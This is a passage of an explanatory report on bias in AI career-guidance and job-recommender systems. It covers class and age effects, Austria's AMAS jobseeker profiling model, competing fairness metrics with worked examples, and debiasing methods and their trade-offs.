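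A woman who would enjoy laboratory work might leave school at 18 and become a cashier. A model that learns from her record to predict occupations from interests and education will learn that people with her interests and education become cashiers. If many people with little education are in her position, the model's suggestions to new school-leavers will reflect the jobs that were available to earlier ones.

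Hanna and colleagues' result doesn't prove that a lack of choice caused the poorer fit. People who stay in education longer may have more time to find out what they like, or the official profiles may describe graduate jobs more accurately. Education is also only a rough measure of class.

### Why class is hard to test

Adamczyk and colleagues could study class in their experiment because they wrote it into the question, which is possible with a chatbot. Job boards usually don't ask for parents' occupation, so researchers can't vary it to test its effect, and the board's owner can't use it to compare suggestions. The reference sample for the Strong inventory also lacks this information.

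Anyone who records class has to choose a measure, such as income or education. The owner of a successful plumbing firm may have a high income and no degree, while a freelance translator may have a degree and a low income, so whether their children count as working-class or middle-class can depend on the measure. The label "first-generation" is also ambiguous. Adamczyk and colleagues treat it as an immigrant background, but American schools often use it for students whose parents didn't go to college, which would make it a measure of class.

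The hardest problem is how to treat qualifications, which many jobs require but which also reflect a person's background. In an invented example, 1,000 people whose parents are graduates and 1,000 people whose parents are not are all interested in law. In the first group, 600 have a degree, compared with 250 in the second. A system suggests the job of solicitor to everyone with a degree and legal secretary to everyone else.

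| | Graduate parents | Other parents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone: told to consider becoming a solicitor | 60% | 25% | 35 points |
| Only people with a degree | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Only people without a degree | 0% | 0% | 0 |

An audit that compares people with equal qualifications will find no class bias, while one that ignores qualifications will find a gap of 35 points. Both calculations are correct. Comparing people with equal qualifications makes more sense if the system is filling vacancies that start next month, because people without a degree can't take the job. The comparison that ignores qualifications is more useful if the system gives career advice, because it could suggest getting a degree. For a sixteen-year-old, who has no degree yet, what matters is whether the system treats her as someone who will never get one. School names and postcodes can lead it to do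 so even if nobody mentions her parents.

Differences in advice can be harder to interpret when only the class in a profile changes than when only the sex does. A student from a poor family may be unable to afford an unpaid internship or a course in another city, so good advice might mention a grant to her but not to a rich student. A test that requires identical answers would count this difference as bias. It would be much harder to justify giving her a lower estimate of ability because of her class.

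Interests are connected with job status. *Are Girls More Ambitious Than Boys?* (Wicht, Miyamoto and Lechner, 2021) describes Linda Gottfredson's theory that children gradually narrow the range of occupations they find acceptable, according to how masculine or feminine a job seems and how much prestige it has. Their sense of their own class helps set the limits. By the time a teenager fills in a questionnaire, she may already have ruled out jobs that seem to be for other sorts of people.

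Wicht and colleagues also analysed national survey data on 10,743 German ninth-graders, who had said what job they would choose if they were free to choose any. The girls' choices were 6.5 points higher on an index of occupational status, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations, and interests explained about half of it. Mechanical work, which interests more boys than girls, often ranks low on the index, while teaching and medicine rank higher. A system that gave girls and boys more similar suggestions could therefore lower the average status of the jobs it suggests to girls, and someone who checked only the balance between the sexes would miss this.

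### How interests differ with age

Age is much easier to record than class, and there are good data on how it relates to interests. In a 2004 conference poster, *Exploring Age and Gender Differences in Vocational Interests*, Thompson, Donnay and colleagues, who worked for the Strong's publisher, compared 11,570 people aged 13 to 59 who had taken a research version of the inventory. They concluded that age had no sizable effect, because it explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in interests overall and between 1 and 5 per cent on each of the six types.

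The average scores tell a less simple story. The scale has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Type | Girls 13–19 | Women 50–59 | Boys 13–19 | Men 50–59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 41.5 | 45.3 | 51.7 | 55.5 |
| Investigative | 45.5 | 49.5 | 46.3 | 54.1 |
| Artistic | 48.8 | 54.2 | 43.5 | 52.3 |
| Social | 48.6 | 52.0 | 41.9 | 50.4 |
| Enterprising | 46.2 | 50.0 | 46.1 | 50.7 |
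| Conventional | 45.8 | 48.8 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

Men in their fifties scored almost nine points higher than teenage boys on both Artistic and Social interests. But age explains little of the total variation, because few respondents were that old (468 were in their fifties) and people of the same age differ so much.

All six scores are higher in the older group. An equal rise in every score would not affect profile matching, but these rises are unequal. Among males, Artistic is the fifth-highest interest in the youngest group and the third-highest in the oldest.

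The sex difference in Social interests is also smaller among older people. Girls scored 6.8 points higher than boys, but women in their fifties scored only 1.6 points higher than men of that age. The gap on Realistic interests stayed at about ten points. Advice about caring and teaching based on an inventory may therefore differ more between boys and girls at school than between men and women in their fifties.

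The age groups in the table are different people, not the same people followed over time, so the table can't show whether a particular boy will become more interested in helping people. The differences may be between generations. Thompson and colleagues also suggest that teenagers may have used the answer "strongly dislike" more freely, and that the older volunteers may have been unusually curious. Earlier studies that followed individuals found interests fairly stable, particularly after 30. The mix of ages among respondents still matters to a developer, and it can be very uneven. More than half of the 1.28 million people in Morris's study of the Strong were between 18 and 22.

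### Austria's job-chances model

Some public employment services use age and sex openly. Before its career chatbot, the Austrian service (AMS) developed a model called AMAS, which estimated each jobseeker's chance of finding work. It was meant to help advisers decide who should get support such as training. Although AMAS did not suggest occupations, such support can affect a career just as much as those suggestions.

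According to Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, the model sorted people into three groups:

- **Group A** had more than a 66 per cent chance of working for at least 90 days in the next seven months. They would get less support, because they were likely to manage without it.
- **Group C** had less than a 25 per cent chance of working for at least 180 days in the next two years. AMS would pass them on to outside organisations.
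- **Group B** was everyone else, and would get most of the support.

The inputs included sex, citizenship, education, health, occupation and region. Slides by the researcher Doris Allhutter list three age bands: under 30, 30 to 49, and 50 or over. AMS intended older people to keep full support whatever their score, which would have limited the effect of age on how much support they received.

Public anger was mostly about sex bias. The firm that built the model published its method in 2018 as *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter). As *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* reports, the documentation includes an illustrative formula in which being female lowers the score by 0.14. In a logistic regression, this multiplies the odds of finding work by e^−0.14, or about 0.87. If a man has a 66 per cent chance of finding work, an otherwise identical woman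 has a 63 per cent chance.

The deduction could help her, because it puts her well within group B, which gets the support, while the man is on the border of group A. Near the 25 per cent line, a similar deduction could hurt a woman by pushing her into group C. So the coefficient shows that the model predicted worse chances for women, but not whether women would have received less help.

The model also counted care duties only for women. The head of AMS defended this by saying that caring for children or relatives had hardly any effect on men's chances in the data. AMS said the system captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. The forecast may well have been right, but that doesn't settle whether it should be used to decide who gets training, especially when training might change a mother's chances.

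A separate version for people under 25 had rather different coefficients. Achterhold and colleagues reconstructed it from published figures:

| Characteristic | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Woman rather than man | +0.20 |
| Aged 20–24 rather than under 20 | +0.29 |
| Care duties (women only) | −1.05 |
| Health impairment | −0.82 |
| Vocational school rather than grade school only | +1.10 |
| High school or university rather than grade school only | +0.93 |

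A childless woman of 22 scores 0.20 higher than a man of the same age, but a mother scores 0.85 lower than a father, because the model does not count a father's children. Education has the largest number in the table. The formula has no term for class, but a young person who left school early because of their background would lose more points for that than a mother loses for her care duties.

Achterhold and colleagues tried this version on data about 678 young jobseekers who had registered in Vienna in 2014, using 30 per cent of them as the test group. It classified 67 per cent correctly. Predicting that none of them would find work would have been about as accurate, because about two-thirds of these jobseekers didn't find work by the model's definition.

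Women in the test group were 9 percentage points more likely than men to find work, but 19 points more likely to get a high score from the model. Among people who did not find work, women were 19 points more likely than men to be wrongly placed in group A, where they would have received less support. This result is uncertain because, judging by the published rates, only about 20 people in the test group got a high score, nearly all of them women. Still, it suggests that a model can harm a group by overestimating its members' chances of finding work.

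Achterhold and colleagues cite a study that found the Flemish employment service's model wrongly predicted long-term unemployment more often for older jobseekers than for younger ones. Because the service first contacts people with a high predicted risk, it may have offered some older people help they didn't need.

AMS planned to introduce its model nationwide in early 2021, but Austria's data protection authority banned it in August 2020. The Federal Administrative Court sided with AMS that December, but a higher court then ordered it to reconsider the case. It ruled for AMS again on 1 September 2025, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The court's reason was that advisers could overrule the model and made the final decision.

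The court ruled in AMS's favor too late to save the algorithm. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that AMS had to delete the data and nearly all of its work, worth about €2.5 million, in the autumn of 2020. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said that AMS would not revive the model and that today one would probably use AI instead of the old regressions. As a result, nobody found out how the finished system would have treated older people or mothers across the country.

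### Younger women, older men

Language models can also learn to associate sex with age. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. Women looked younger than men on every platform studied, and the gap was widest for well-paid, high-status occupations. American census data show no such general age difference between working men and women. The researchers also found that nine language models associated men with older age and women with younger age. In one of them, GPT-2 Large, social categories (such as "intern" or "chief of staff") that were more strongly associated with men also tended to be more strongly associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87.

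The researchers then asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, to write CVs for applicants to 54 occupations. They varied only the applicant's name, using 16 female and 16 male names, and collected 34,560 CVs. On average, the invented women were 1.6 years younger than the invented men and had 0.9 years less relevant experience.

When ChatGPT scored the CVs from 1 to 100, it gave older applicants higher scores. Each extra year of age added only about 0.04 points more to a man's score than to a woman's, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Young women scored higher than young men. Older applicants' CVs can list more experience, so their higher scores don't necessarily reflect prejudice.

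If a career chatbot makes the same assumption about a woman who hasn't mentioned her age, it might suggest a more junior job to her than to a man. Guilbeault and colleagues did not test this, and a gap of 1.6 years would rarely change the advice much. The model they studied is also more than two years old.

### Do older people get different suggestions?

None of these studies answers that question directly. Adamczyk and colleagues used no age labels, and Nair and colleagues' audit did not include age. Zhang and Kuhn gave half their profiles on the Chinese job boards an age in the mid-twenties and half an age in the mid-thirties, but used them to compare men with women. Even a comparison between those two age groups would reveal little about how a job board treats someone of 58.

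In a master's thesis, Riedl (2023) studied whether job coaches use AI matching tools with jobseekers over 50. Riedl describes these jobseekers as not very flexible about changing occupation and argues that the tools could show them suitable alternatives. The research was qualitative and about coaches and their clients, so it doesn't establish whether the tools would suggest the same alternatives to a younger person.

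A direct test of age bias would have to allow for the fact that age is sometimes relevant. Someone who starts a three-year course at 30 and retires at 67 can use it for 34 years, while someone who starts at 60 can use it for only four. Leaving the course off the older person's list might be sensible, although some people would want it anyway. It would be harder to justify hiding a vacancy that both could start immediately.

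## What would count as a fair set of suggestions?

Leaving a three-year course off a 60-year-old's list can be considerate or unfair, depending on what career guidance should do for people. Researchers have turned several competing answers into formulas. *Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain* (Kumar, Grosz and colleagues, 2023) lists 25 measures from 22 studies. Most are variations on a few ideas, which the invented technician data can illustrate.

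In that example, the sex-blind model suggests the job to everyone who likes repairing machines, which is 600 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women. Of these, 180 men and 20 women became technicians. Another 20 men and 8 women became technicians although they had said they didn't like repairing machines. In the formulas below, S = 1 means the system suggests the job to a person, and Y = 1 means the person became a technician. P(S = 1 | women) is the share of women who get the suggestion.

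### How often each group gets a suggestion

Demographic parity requires equal rates:

P(S = 1 | women) = P(S = 1 | men)

The rates here are 20 and 60 per cent, so the model fails. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to this measure. A system could pass by choosing carefully for one group and carelessly for the other, for example by suggesting the job to 600 men who like machines and 600 women picked at random. Parity also rules out a perfect prediction, because a model that identified exactly the 228 future technicians would suggest the job to 20 per cent of men and 2.8 per cent of women. This second objection is weaker for guidance than for lending, the paper's main example, because guidance does not aim to predict who will become a technician.

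Differential fairness measures how far a system is from parity. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, put a limit, ε (epsilon), on the ratio between any two groups' rates:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(S = s | group i) / P(S = s | group j) ≤ e^ε

The limit applies both to getting the suggestion (s = 1) and to not getting it (s = 0). Men get it three times as often as women, and women go without it twice as often as men. The larger ratio determines ε, which is ln 3, or about 1.10. Equal rates would give an ε of zero. Under the American "80% rule", a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's is a warning sign. That threshold corresponds to an ε of 0.22.

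This measure is useful for combinations such as working-class women, because a limit that holds for every combination of sex and class also holds for sex and class separately. The reverse is not always true. In Foulds and colleagues' example of university admissions, ε was 0.23 for gender and 0.87 for race, but 1.51 for the two combined.

Foulds and colleagues also subtract the ε already present in the data, to isolate what an algorithm adds. Men in the example became technicians 7.1 times as often as women, which gives an ε of 1.97. The model's ε is 1.10, which is 0.87 lower, so by this standard the model reduces the imbalance. Foulds and colleagues call this the more politically conservative measure, since it does not try to correct unfairness in the original data.

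### Who is reached, and how often the suggestion comes true

Equal opportunity compares only people for whom the suggestion was right:

P(S = 1 | Y = 1, women) = P(S = 1 | Y = 1, men)

The model suggested the job to 180 of the 200 men who became technicians (90 per cent) and 20 of the 28 women (71 per cent). *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes a version that applies the ε limit to these rates. Here ε is 0.23, so the model narrowly misses the 80 per cent standard.

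Calibration compares people with the same score:

P(Y = 1 | score, women) = P(Y = 1 | score, men)

The model is not calibrated for either sex, because its score of 25 per cent for people who like machines is too low for men (30 per cent entered the job) and too high for women (10 per cent). An adviser who told a woman that one in four people like her became technicians would mislead her. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, distinguishes calibration from predictive parity, which groups together everyone above the cut-off, whatever their exact score. In this example the two are equivalent for people who get the suggestion, because they all have the same score.

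### Errors in the average score

Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, designed measures for recommender systems, with university courses as their main example. They compare predicted ratings with real ones. If entry into the job takes the place of a rating, and "error" means a group's average score minus the share who entered, the measures for one occupation are:

non-parity = |women's average score − men's average score|

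absolute unfairness = | |women's error| − |men's error| |

value unfairness = |women's error − men's error|

Men's average score is 15.9 per cent, and 20 per cent of them became technicians. Women's average is 6.9 per cent, and 2.8 per cent did. Non-parity is therefore 9.1 points. The scores are 4.1 points too low for men and 4.1 points too high for women. Because these errors are the same size, absolute unfairness is zero, and a developer who reported only that measure would miss the value unfairness of 8.1 points.

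Yao and Huang also measure underestimation separately, for settings where a missing recommendation does more harm than an extra one. Career guidance seems to be such a setting. In the technician data, however, men are the wronged group by this measure, because the model underestimates how many of them entered the trade.

### Changing someone's sex

The sex-blind model passes a label-flip test, since changing the stated sex in a profile changes nothing. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call leaving sex out "fairness through unawareness" and propose a stricter test. They ask whether the prediction would be the same if the person had belonged to the other group all along:

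P(S = 1 if she had been a man | her answers, woman) = P(S = 1 | her answers, woman)

A developer would work this out in three steps. She first infers traits that do not depend on sex, perhaps a general curiosity about how things work. She then changes the person's sex, and finally recalculates everything that sex influences, including the answer about machines.

Suppose growing up female led 400 of the 1,000 women to say no when they would otherwise have said yes. The model would then have given 400 more of them the suggestion had they been men, so it fails. If instead sex influenced no one's answer, and the gap arose only from who took the survey, the model passes. The table of answers is the same in both cases, so the developer has to supply a theory of what causes what. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption.

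The simplest way to pass is to use only inputs that sex does not influence. In career guidance, this could exclude many questions about interests, leaving little to base advice on.

The sex-aware model from the same example gives very different results:

| Measure | Sex-blind model | Sex-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion rate, men and women | 60% and 20% | 60% and 0% |
| Differential fairness (ε) | 1.10 | No finite limit |
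| Future technicians reached, men and women | 90% and 71% | 90% and 0% |
| Calibrated for each sex | No | Yes |
| Non-parity | 9.1 points | 17.2 points |
| Absolute unfairness | 0 | 0 |
| Value unfairness | 8.1 points | 0 |
| Label-flip test | No change | Suggestion changes for 800 people |

The sex-aware model never suggests the job to a woman, even though it is calibrated and has no absolute or value unfairness. Those measures are calculated from the model's scores, not from the list of suggestions, which is all the person sees.

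### What the suggestions offer

Two groups can get equally many suggestions of very different worth. Kumar and colleagues describe a measure called user group fairness, which compares any property of the lists:

|average of F over women's lists − average of F over men's lists|

F could be pay, occupational status or years of training. *Closing the Gender Wage Gap* (2022) applies the idea to pay. In its unmodified recommender, the jobs recommended to women paid 3.1 per cent less on average than those recommended to men, but the medians differed by only 0.9 per cent. The jobs recommended to women paid 13.5 per cent less in legal work, but 8.9 per cent more in security, defence and policing.

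An overall figure can hide larger gaps within sectors. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, reports that women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired. But in real estate and architecture, they were 27 per cent of matched candidates and 14.6 per cent of those shortlisted. Pay gaps also remained within 15 of 20 sectors.

Other measures compare the lists directly to find how much they differ, but not which is better. Suppose a woman's list is nurse, laboratory technician, teacher, optician, and the list for an otherwise identical man is laboratory technician, nurse, teacher, electrician. Two of the five different occupations appear on only one list, so the set difference rate is 40 per cent. The lists differ in three of the four positions, so the list difference rate is 75 per cent.

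*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) introduces a "stereotype congruence rate", the share of recommended occupations that match the stereotype for the person's gender. It counts an occupation as male or female only if that gender makes up at least 60 per cent of the American workforce in that occupation. A result is hard to interpret without knowing the rate that fair suggestions would produce, which can be well above zero. If equal numbers of men and women get the same mix, with 40 per cent male occupations, 30 per cent female and the rest neutral, the rate is 35 per cent, the average of 40 and 30.

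Two people can get identical lists of occupations but different advice, which a measure that looks only at occupations would miss. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) reports two large experiments in which four leading language models advised male and female job candidates on a negotiation. The models recommended lower salary targets to women. They also prioritized flexibility, caregiving and well-being more for women, and pay, mobility and advancement more for men.

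### Why the measures conflict

Three of the rates above are tied together by arithmetic:

suggestion rate = share who enter the job × share of them reached ÷ share of suggestions that come true

This is 0.20 × 0.90 ÷ 0.30 = 0.60 for men and 0.028 × 0.714 ÷ 0.10 = 0.20 for women. If a developer improved the model so that it also reached 90 per cent of female technicians, and 30 per cent of its suggestions to women came true, the formula would give women a suggestion rate of 8.4 per cent, against 60 per cent for men. As long as men enter the job 7.1 times as often as women, at least one of the other three rates has to differ between them.

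Stricter versions conflict even in pairs. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible two at a time when groups enter at different rates, unless the predictions are perfect or useless. Equal error rates add to equal opportunity the requirement that unsuitable people get the suggestion equally often in both groups. If p is the share of a group who enter, a the suggestion rate among them and b the rate among everyone else, then:

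suggestion rate = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If a and b are the same for both sexes but p differs, the suggestion rates can be equal only if a = b. The system would then suggest the job to future technicians no more often than to anyone else.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for calibration. Calibrated scores can have the same average in each group, both among people who enter and among people who don't, only if prediction is perfect or the groups' entry rates are equal. Even meeting all these conditions approximately requires being close to one of those two cases. The problem predates machine learning. Smola and Smola trace it to work on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s, including a 1973 paper by Nancy Cole, who also took part in the dispute over interest inventories.

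Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate how much unfairness there is to distribute. For a model whose scores are accurate for the population as a whole:

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (men's share of technicians − men's share of everyone else)

Imbalance here means a difference in average scores between men and women with the same outcome. For the sex-blind model, the right-hand side is 0.089 × (0.877 − 0.451), or about 0.038. Miscalibration accounts for 0.020 of this and imbalance for 0.017, with the remainder due to rounding. The sex-aware model is slightly more accurate, so its total is 0.036, but all of it is imbalance. Better information about people therefore reduces the total, while adjustments that leave accuracy unchanged only shift unfairness between miscalibration and imbalance. The two terms can also cancel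 out, so a small total doesn't guarantee that both are small.

Adding more measures to the checklist doesn't solve the problem either. Smola and Smola show that if two groups' data differ at all, a system can pass any finite list of tests and still fail another one. Their proof represents the difference between the groups as an arrow and each test as a direction. A test misses the difference if its direction is at right angles to the arrow, but a test along the arrow always detects it. This is less alarming for career guidance than it sounds, because their definition of a test includes comparisons that nobody would care about. It is still a good reason against certifying a system as "fair" just because it passed five tests.

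### When past careers count as the truth

Equal opportunity and calibration both take past careers as the right answer, so they inherit past barriers.

Suppose women who liked machines would have entered at the men's rate if there had been no barriers. Counting the eight who had said no, the model then reaches 60 of 68 suitable women, or 88 per cent, almost the same as for men. Suppose barriers also kept out women who said no, and 5 per cent of them would otherwise have entered, as among men. There are then 40 such women instead of eight, and the model reaches only 60 of 100 suitable women. The same suggestions therefore reach 71, 88 or 60 per cent of suitable women, depending on an assumption that can't be tested with the data.

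Hardt and colleagues recognise this limit. Measures like theirs use only the group, the prediction and the outcome, so they can't distinguish situations that produce the same figures for different reasons. Kusner and colleagues add that if people in the training data did not have equal opportunities, enforcing equal opportunity on the model will not correct that inequality.

Editing the data until the groups look alike is not enough either. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to give the groups equal success rates. The usual measures then showed parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10 per cent when they checked against data from audit studies, which typically test employers with matched applications.

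### What does guidance owe people?

The choice of measure depends on what guidance is for. One view is that guidance should respect the preferences people express. People who give the same answers should get the same suggestions, and if more men ask for technical work, more men will have it suggested to them. The best argument for this view is that a woman knows better than a developer what she enjoys. Yao and Huang consider demographic parity appropriate only when preferences are unrelated to sex, and warn that enforcing it elsewhere may significantly damage recommendation quality.

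But people also learn to want what seems open to them. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) cites an essay in which Arneson argues that equality of opportunity cannot deal with "stunted ambition". A girl who has never seen a woman repair anything for a living may sincerely say that she doesn't want to work with machines. If a system follows her answer, its suggestions will also reflect whatever narrowed her interests.

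People who want career guidance to widen options can argue, as Prediger and Cole did in the 1970s, that a missed suggestion does more harm than an unwanted one. Unexpected suggestions also produce information, so Fawaz recommends that job sites sometimes show vacancies with lower predicted scores at random.

A list has limited room, so each added suggestion could push out an occupation the person would have preferred. To suggest "technician" to 60 per cent of women, the system would have to add 400 women who said they did not like machines, only about four of whom became technicians. The share of female technicians it reaches would rise from 71 to 86 per cent, but the share of its technician suggestions to women that came true would fall from 10 to 4 per cent. *STEP* (2026), which presents a model for recommending career paths, also warns that the benefits of advice can shrink or even reverse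 when many competing jobseekers get the same recommendation.

A third approach takes the present workforce as the standard. Islam, Keya and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering*, built a recommender for careers and college majors that is penalised when ε exceeds a target. They chose a target of zero, which encourages parity. Setting the target at the ε already in the data would penalise only an increase over existing differences, and assumes that those differences are legitimate. In the technician example, that target would allow the system to suggest the job to men seven times as often as to women.

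The case for matching suggestions to the current workforce is practical. If someone trains for three years and then can't find an employer, she bears the loss, not the developer. Matching the workforce also saves the developer from guessing at preferences that nobody has expressed. However, it treats the results of past barriers as a reason to keep them. *STEP* makes this point about all models trained on past careers, which may steer people towards jobs they are historically likely to enter and away from jobs in which they could succeed with support.

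The practical argument is a better reason to tell people about barriers than to hide occupations from them, as Prediger and Cole also thought. A list can include "technician", note that few women have entered the trade locally, and name employers who train women. Limited room is also less of a problem if a system shows its less obvious suggestions separately from the closest matches. For career guidance, giving the same suggestions for the same answers seems a reasonable minimum, with some wider options added. An employment service that has to fill a vacancy next week has more reason to consider a person's chance of being hired.

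### Class and qualifications

Whether suggestions seem fair by class depends largely on whether the measure takes qualifications into account. Kumar and colleagues describe an audit in which education, birthplace and residence permits affected which candidates a system selected, and note that these are often requirements rather than biases.

Chouldechova points out that a developer can apply any of the criteria she describes among people who share another characteristic. Foulds and colleagues define a version of ε that is calculated within each such group and takes the largest value. In the earlier solicitor example, 60 per cent of people with graduate parents got the suggestion, compared with 25 per cent of the others, so ε is 0.88. Among people with degrees, it is zero. Foulds and colleagues recommend the adjusted version when a legitimate factor explains the difference and the unadjusted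 one when the cause is structural disadvantage, but both can be true when the factor is a degree.

The purpose of the advice can determine which version to use. The adjusted one suits filling vacancies, and the unadjusted one suits advising a sixteen-year-old who can still get a degree. Adding "solicitor" to her list will do little to widen her real options unless the system also shows her the route, what it costs and which grants she could get.

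Respecting stated preferences is also harder when money limits them. Suppose becoming a solicitor takes six years of training and becoming a legal secretary takes one. The average suggestion then involves 4 years of training for people with graduate parents and 2.25 years for the others. The system could be suggesting less ambitious careers to people because they are poorer, or because they said they needed to earn soon. A developer can find out by recording how soon each person needs an income and comparing the suggestions made to people who gave the same answer. The system should also ask whether a grant would change that answer.

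### Age and time to retrain

Remaining working time may justify different suggestions, but researchers can't compare people of different ages who have the same amount of it, as they can with people who have the same degree. If everyone retires at 67, everyone with 20 working years left is 47, so there is nobody older or younger to compare them with. Adjusting for remaining time would therefore make any age difference in the suggestions look justified.

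A developer can instead state how many years a course takes to pay for itself, and check the suggestions against that figure. Suppose a three-year course costs €30,000 in fees and lost wages and then raises annual pay by €6,000. It pays for itself after five years of work, so someone who retires at 67 can start as late as 59 without losing money. If the system stops suggesting the course to people over 45, a lack of time before retirement doesn't explain the cutoff. Someone who started at 62 would lose money, but showing them the course with a note about the cost is better than leaving it out.

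Calibration offers older people little protection, because an accurate score reflects employers' reluctance to hire them.

The expected result of a label-flip test for age should depend on the suggestion. Changing the age from 35 to 58 may reasonably move a long course down the list, but it should not move a vacancy that requires no retraining.

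## Can the bias be removed, and do people accept the result?

A developer can reduce the difference between the careers suggested to men and women by changing the data, the model or the finished list. Krause, Göritz and Gratz (2025), in *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations*, reviewed such methods for recommender systems and found that most change the model. Islam and colleagues published one such method designed for careers, neural fair collaborative filtering, in 2020. A later experiment on whether students accept debiased suggestions used its central step.

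### Subtracting the average difference

Most people have one occupation or college major but have liked hundreds of films or web pages. The method therefore first learns people's tastes from these likes, then uses those tastes to recommend careers.

1. **Pre-training.** A neural network learns to predict which films people rated or which Facebook pages they liked. In the process it gives each person a vector, a list of 128 numbers, so that people with similar tastes have similar numbers. The network never sees anyone's sex, but a liking for the Barbie page carries some information about it.
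2. **Finding the difference.** The developer averages the women's vectors and the men's vectors, subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to a length of 1. This gives v, the direction in which women and men differ on average.
3. **Subtraction.** Each person's vector p loses whatever part of it lies in that direction: p′ = p − (p · v)v.
4. **Fine-tuning.** The network learns to predict careers from the corrected vectors. It minimises its prediction error plus 0.1 times the average ε across careers (the measure of unequal suggestion rates defined earlier).

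Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with the average woman at (7, 9) and the average man at (1, 1). The difference is (6, 8), which has a length of 10, so v is (0.6, 0.8). For a woman at (10, 5), p · v is 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10. Subtracting 10 times v moves her to (4, −3). A man at (7, 1) also moves to (4, −3), so the two now get the same suggestions.

A second woman, at (13, 9), also ends up at (4, −3). Her tastes differed from the first woman's only along the direction of the average difference between the sexes, so the method erased that difference. If an interest in machines lies mostly along that direction, the system will lose much of its ability to tell women who like machines from women who don't.

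The subtraction also equalises only the averages. If men's tastes vary more than women's, for example, the corrected vectors may still contain some information about sex that the network can use. The penalty in the fourth step deals with some of this remaining information, and with the fact that more men than women in the data chose subjects such as computer science.

### What the correction changed

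Islam and colleagues tested the method on 4,920 users of the film recommendation site MovieLens who had stated an occupation and 13,362 Facebook users who had stated a college major. They compared it with the same network without either correction. They counted a "hit" when a person's real occupation ranked in the top five of 17, or their real major in the top ten of about 100.

| | MovieLens, uncorrected | MovieLens, corrected | Facebook, uncorrected | Facebook, corrected |
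|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ε | 0.188 | 0.083 | 0.376 | 0.302 |
| Hit rate | 66.7% | 67.0% | 55.9% | 55.1% |

Random guessing would score about 29 per cent on MovieLens and 10 per cent on Facebook. The network did better than this, and the corrections removed almost none of its advantage. An ε of 0.188 means that one sex's average score for a typical occupation was 1.21 times the other's. The corrections reduced this ratio to 1.09, but for majors they reduced it only from 1.46 to 1.35.

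Which correction was more effective depended on the dataset. On the Facebook data, subtraction alone lowered ε only from 0.376 to 0.363, while the penalty alone lowered it to 0.314. On MovieLens, subtraction was more effective.

Islam and colleagues also looked at each person's top suggestion. Women were 27 per cent of the computer science majors in the Facebook data and 48 per cent of the people to whom the corrected system suggested computer science first. But 62 per cent of these Facebook users were women, so if the test group had the same mix, men were still about 1.8 times as likely as women to get that suggestion. Under an uncorrected system that matched the data, men would have been 4.4 times as likely to get it.

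None of this shows that the suggestions were good career advice. A hit means that the system correctly guessed what somebody already did or studied, and the occupation it suggested most often to both male and female MovieLens users was "college/grad student".

### Later methods for jobs and courses

The Dutch recommender in *Closing the Gender Wage Gap* (2022) uses the text of about 900,000 CVs and 12 million vacancies. Its developers trained three networks together. The first rewrites the numbers that represent a CV, the second uses them to predict which industries interest the jobseeker, and the third, called the adversary, is trained to predict the person's sex. The first network scores well when the second's predictions are accurate and the third's are not.

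They compared this with a simpler remedy, replacing words such as "she" and "woman" with neutral ones.

| | Original | Words replaced | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's average suggested pay minus women's, per year | €1,680 | €1,900 | €180 |
| The same gap between medians, per hour | €0.22 | €0.67 | €0.33 |
| Sex guessed correctly from the CV | 86% | 85% | 82% |
| Share of people's preferred industries identified | 37% | 38% | 21% |

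Replacing words did not help. The adversary nearly eliminated the gap in average pay between men and women, but the gap in median pay grew slightly. A program could still predict a person's sex from most CVs.

The last row shows the main drawback. Overall accuracy fell only from 90 to 89 per cent, but most people are not interested in most industries, so a model can be accurate by mostly predicting "no". In legal work, the hourly pay gap shrank from €3.90 to €0.19, but the share of interested people whom the model identified fell from 45 to 9 per cent. Men and women who want legal work gain little from equal suggestions if the model fails to identify most of them.

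Krause and colleagues found a cheaper method for adult education courses. Their model calculates how well a course suits a person as follows:

score = match with the person's tastes + general popularity + popularity with the person's sex

In gender deconfounding, the model learns all three parts from people's past choices, and the developer then leaves out the last one when making suggestions. The model has separate terms for women and men because, if it had only a term for "female", leaving that term out would give everyone the suggestions meant for a typical man.

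| | Average difference between a course's rank for women and for men | Ranking accuracy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.80 places | 0.73 |
| Subtracting the average difference, as in 2020 | 2.24 places | 0.72 |
| Subtracting the average of the person's own sex | 1.82 places | 0.72 |
| Gender deconfounding | 1.43 places | 0.73 |

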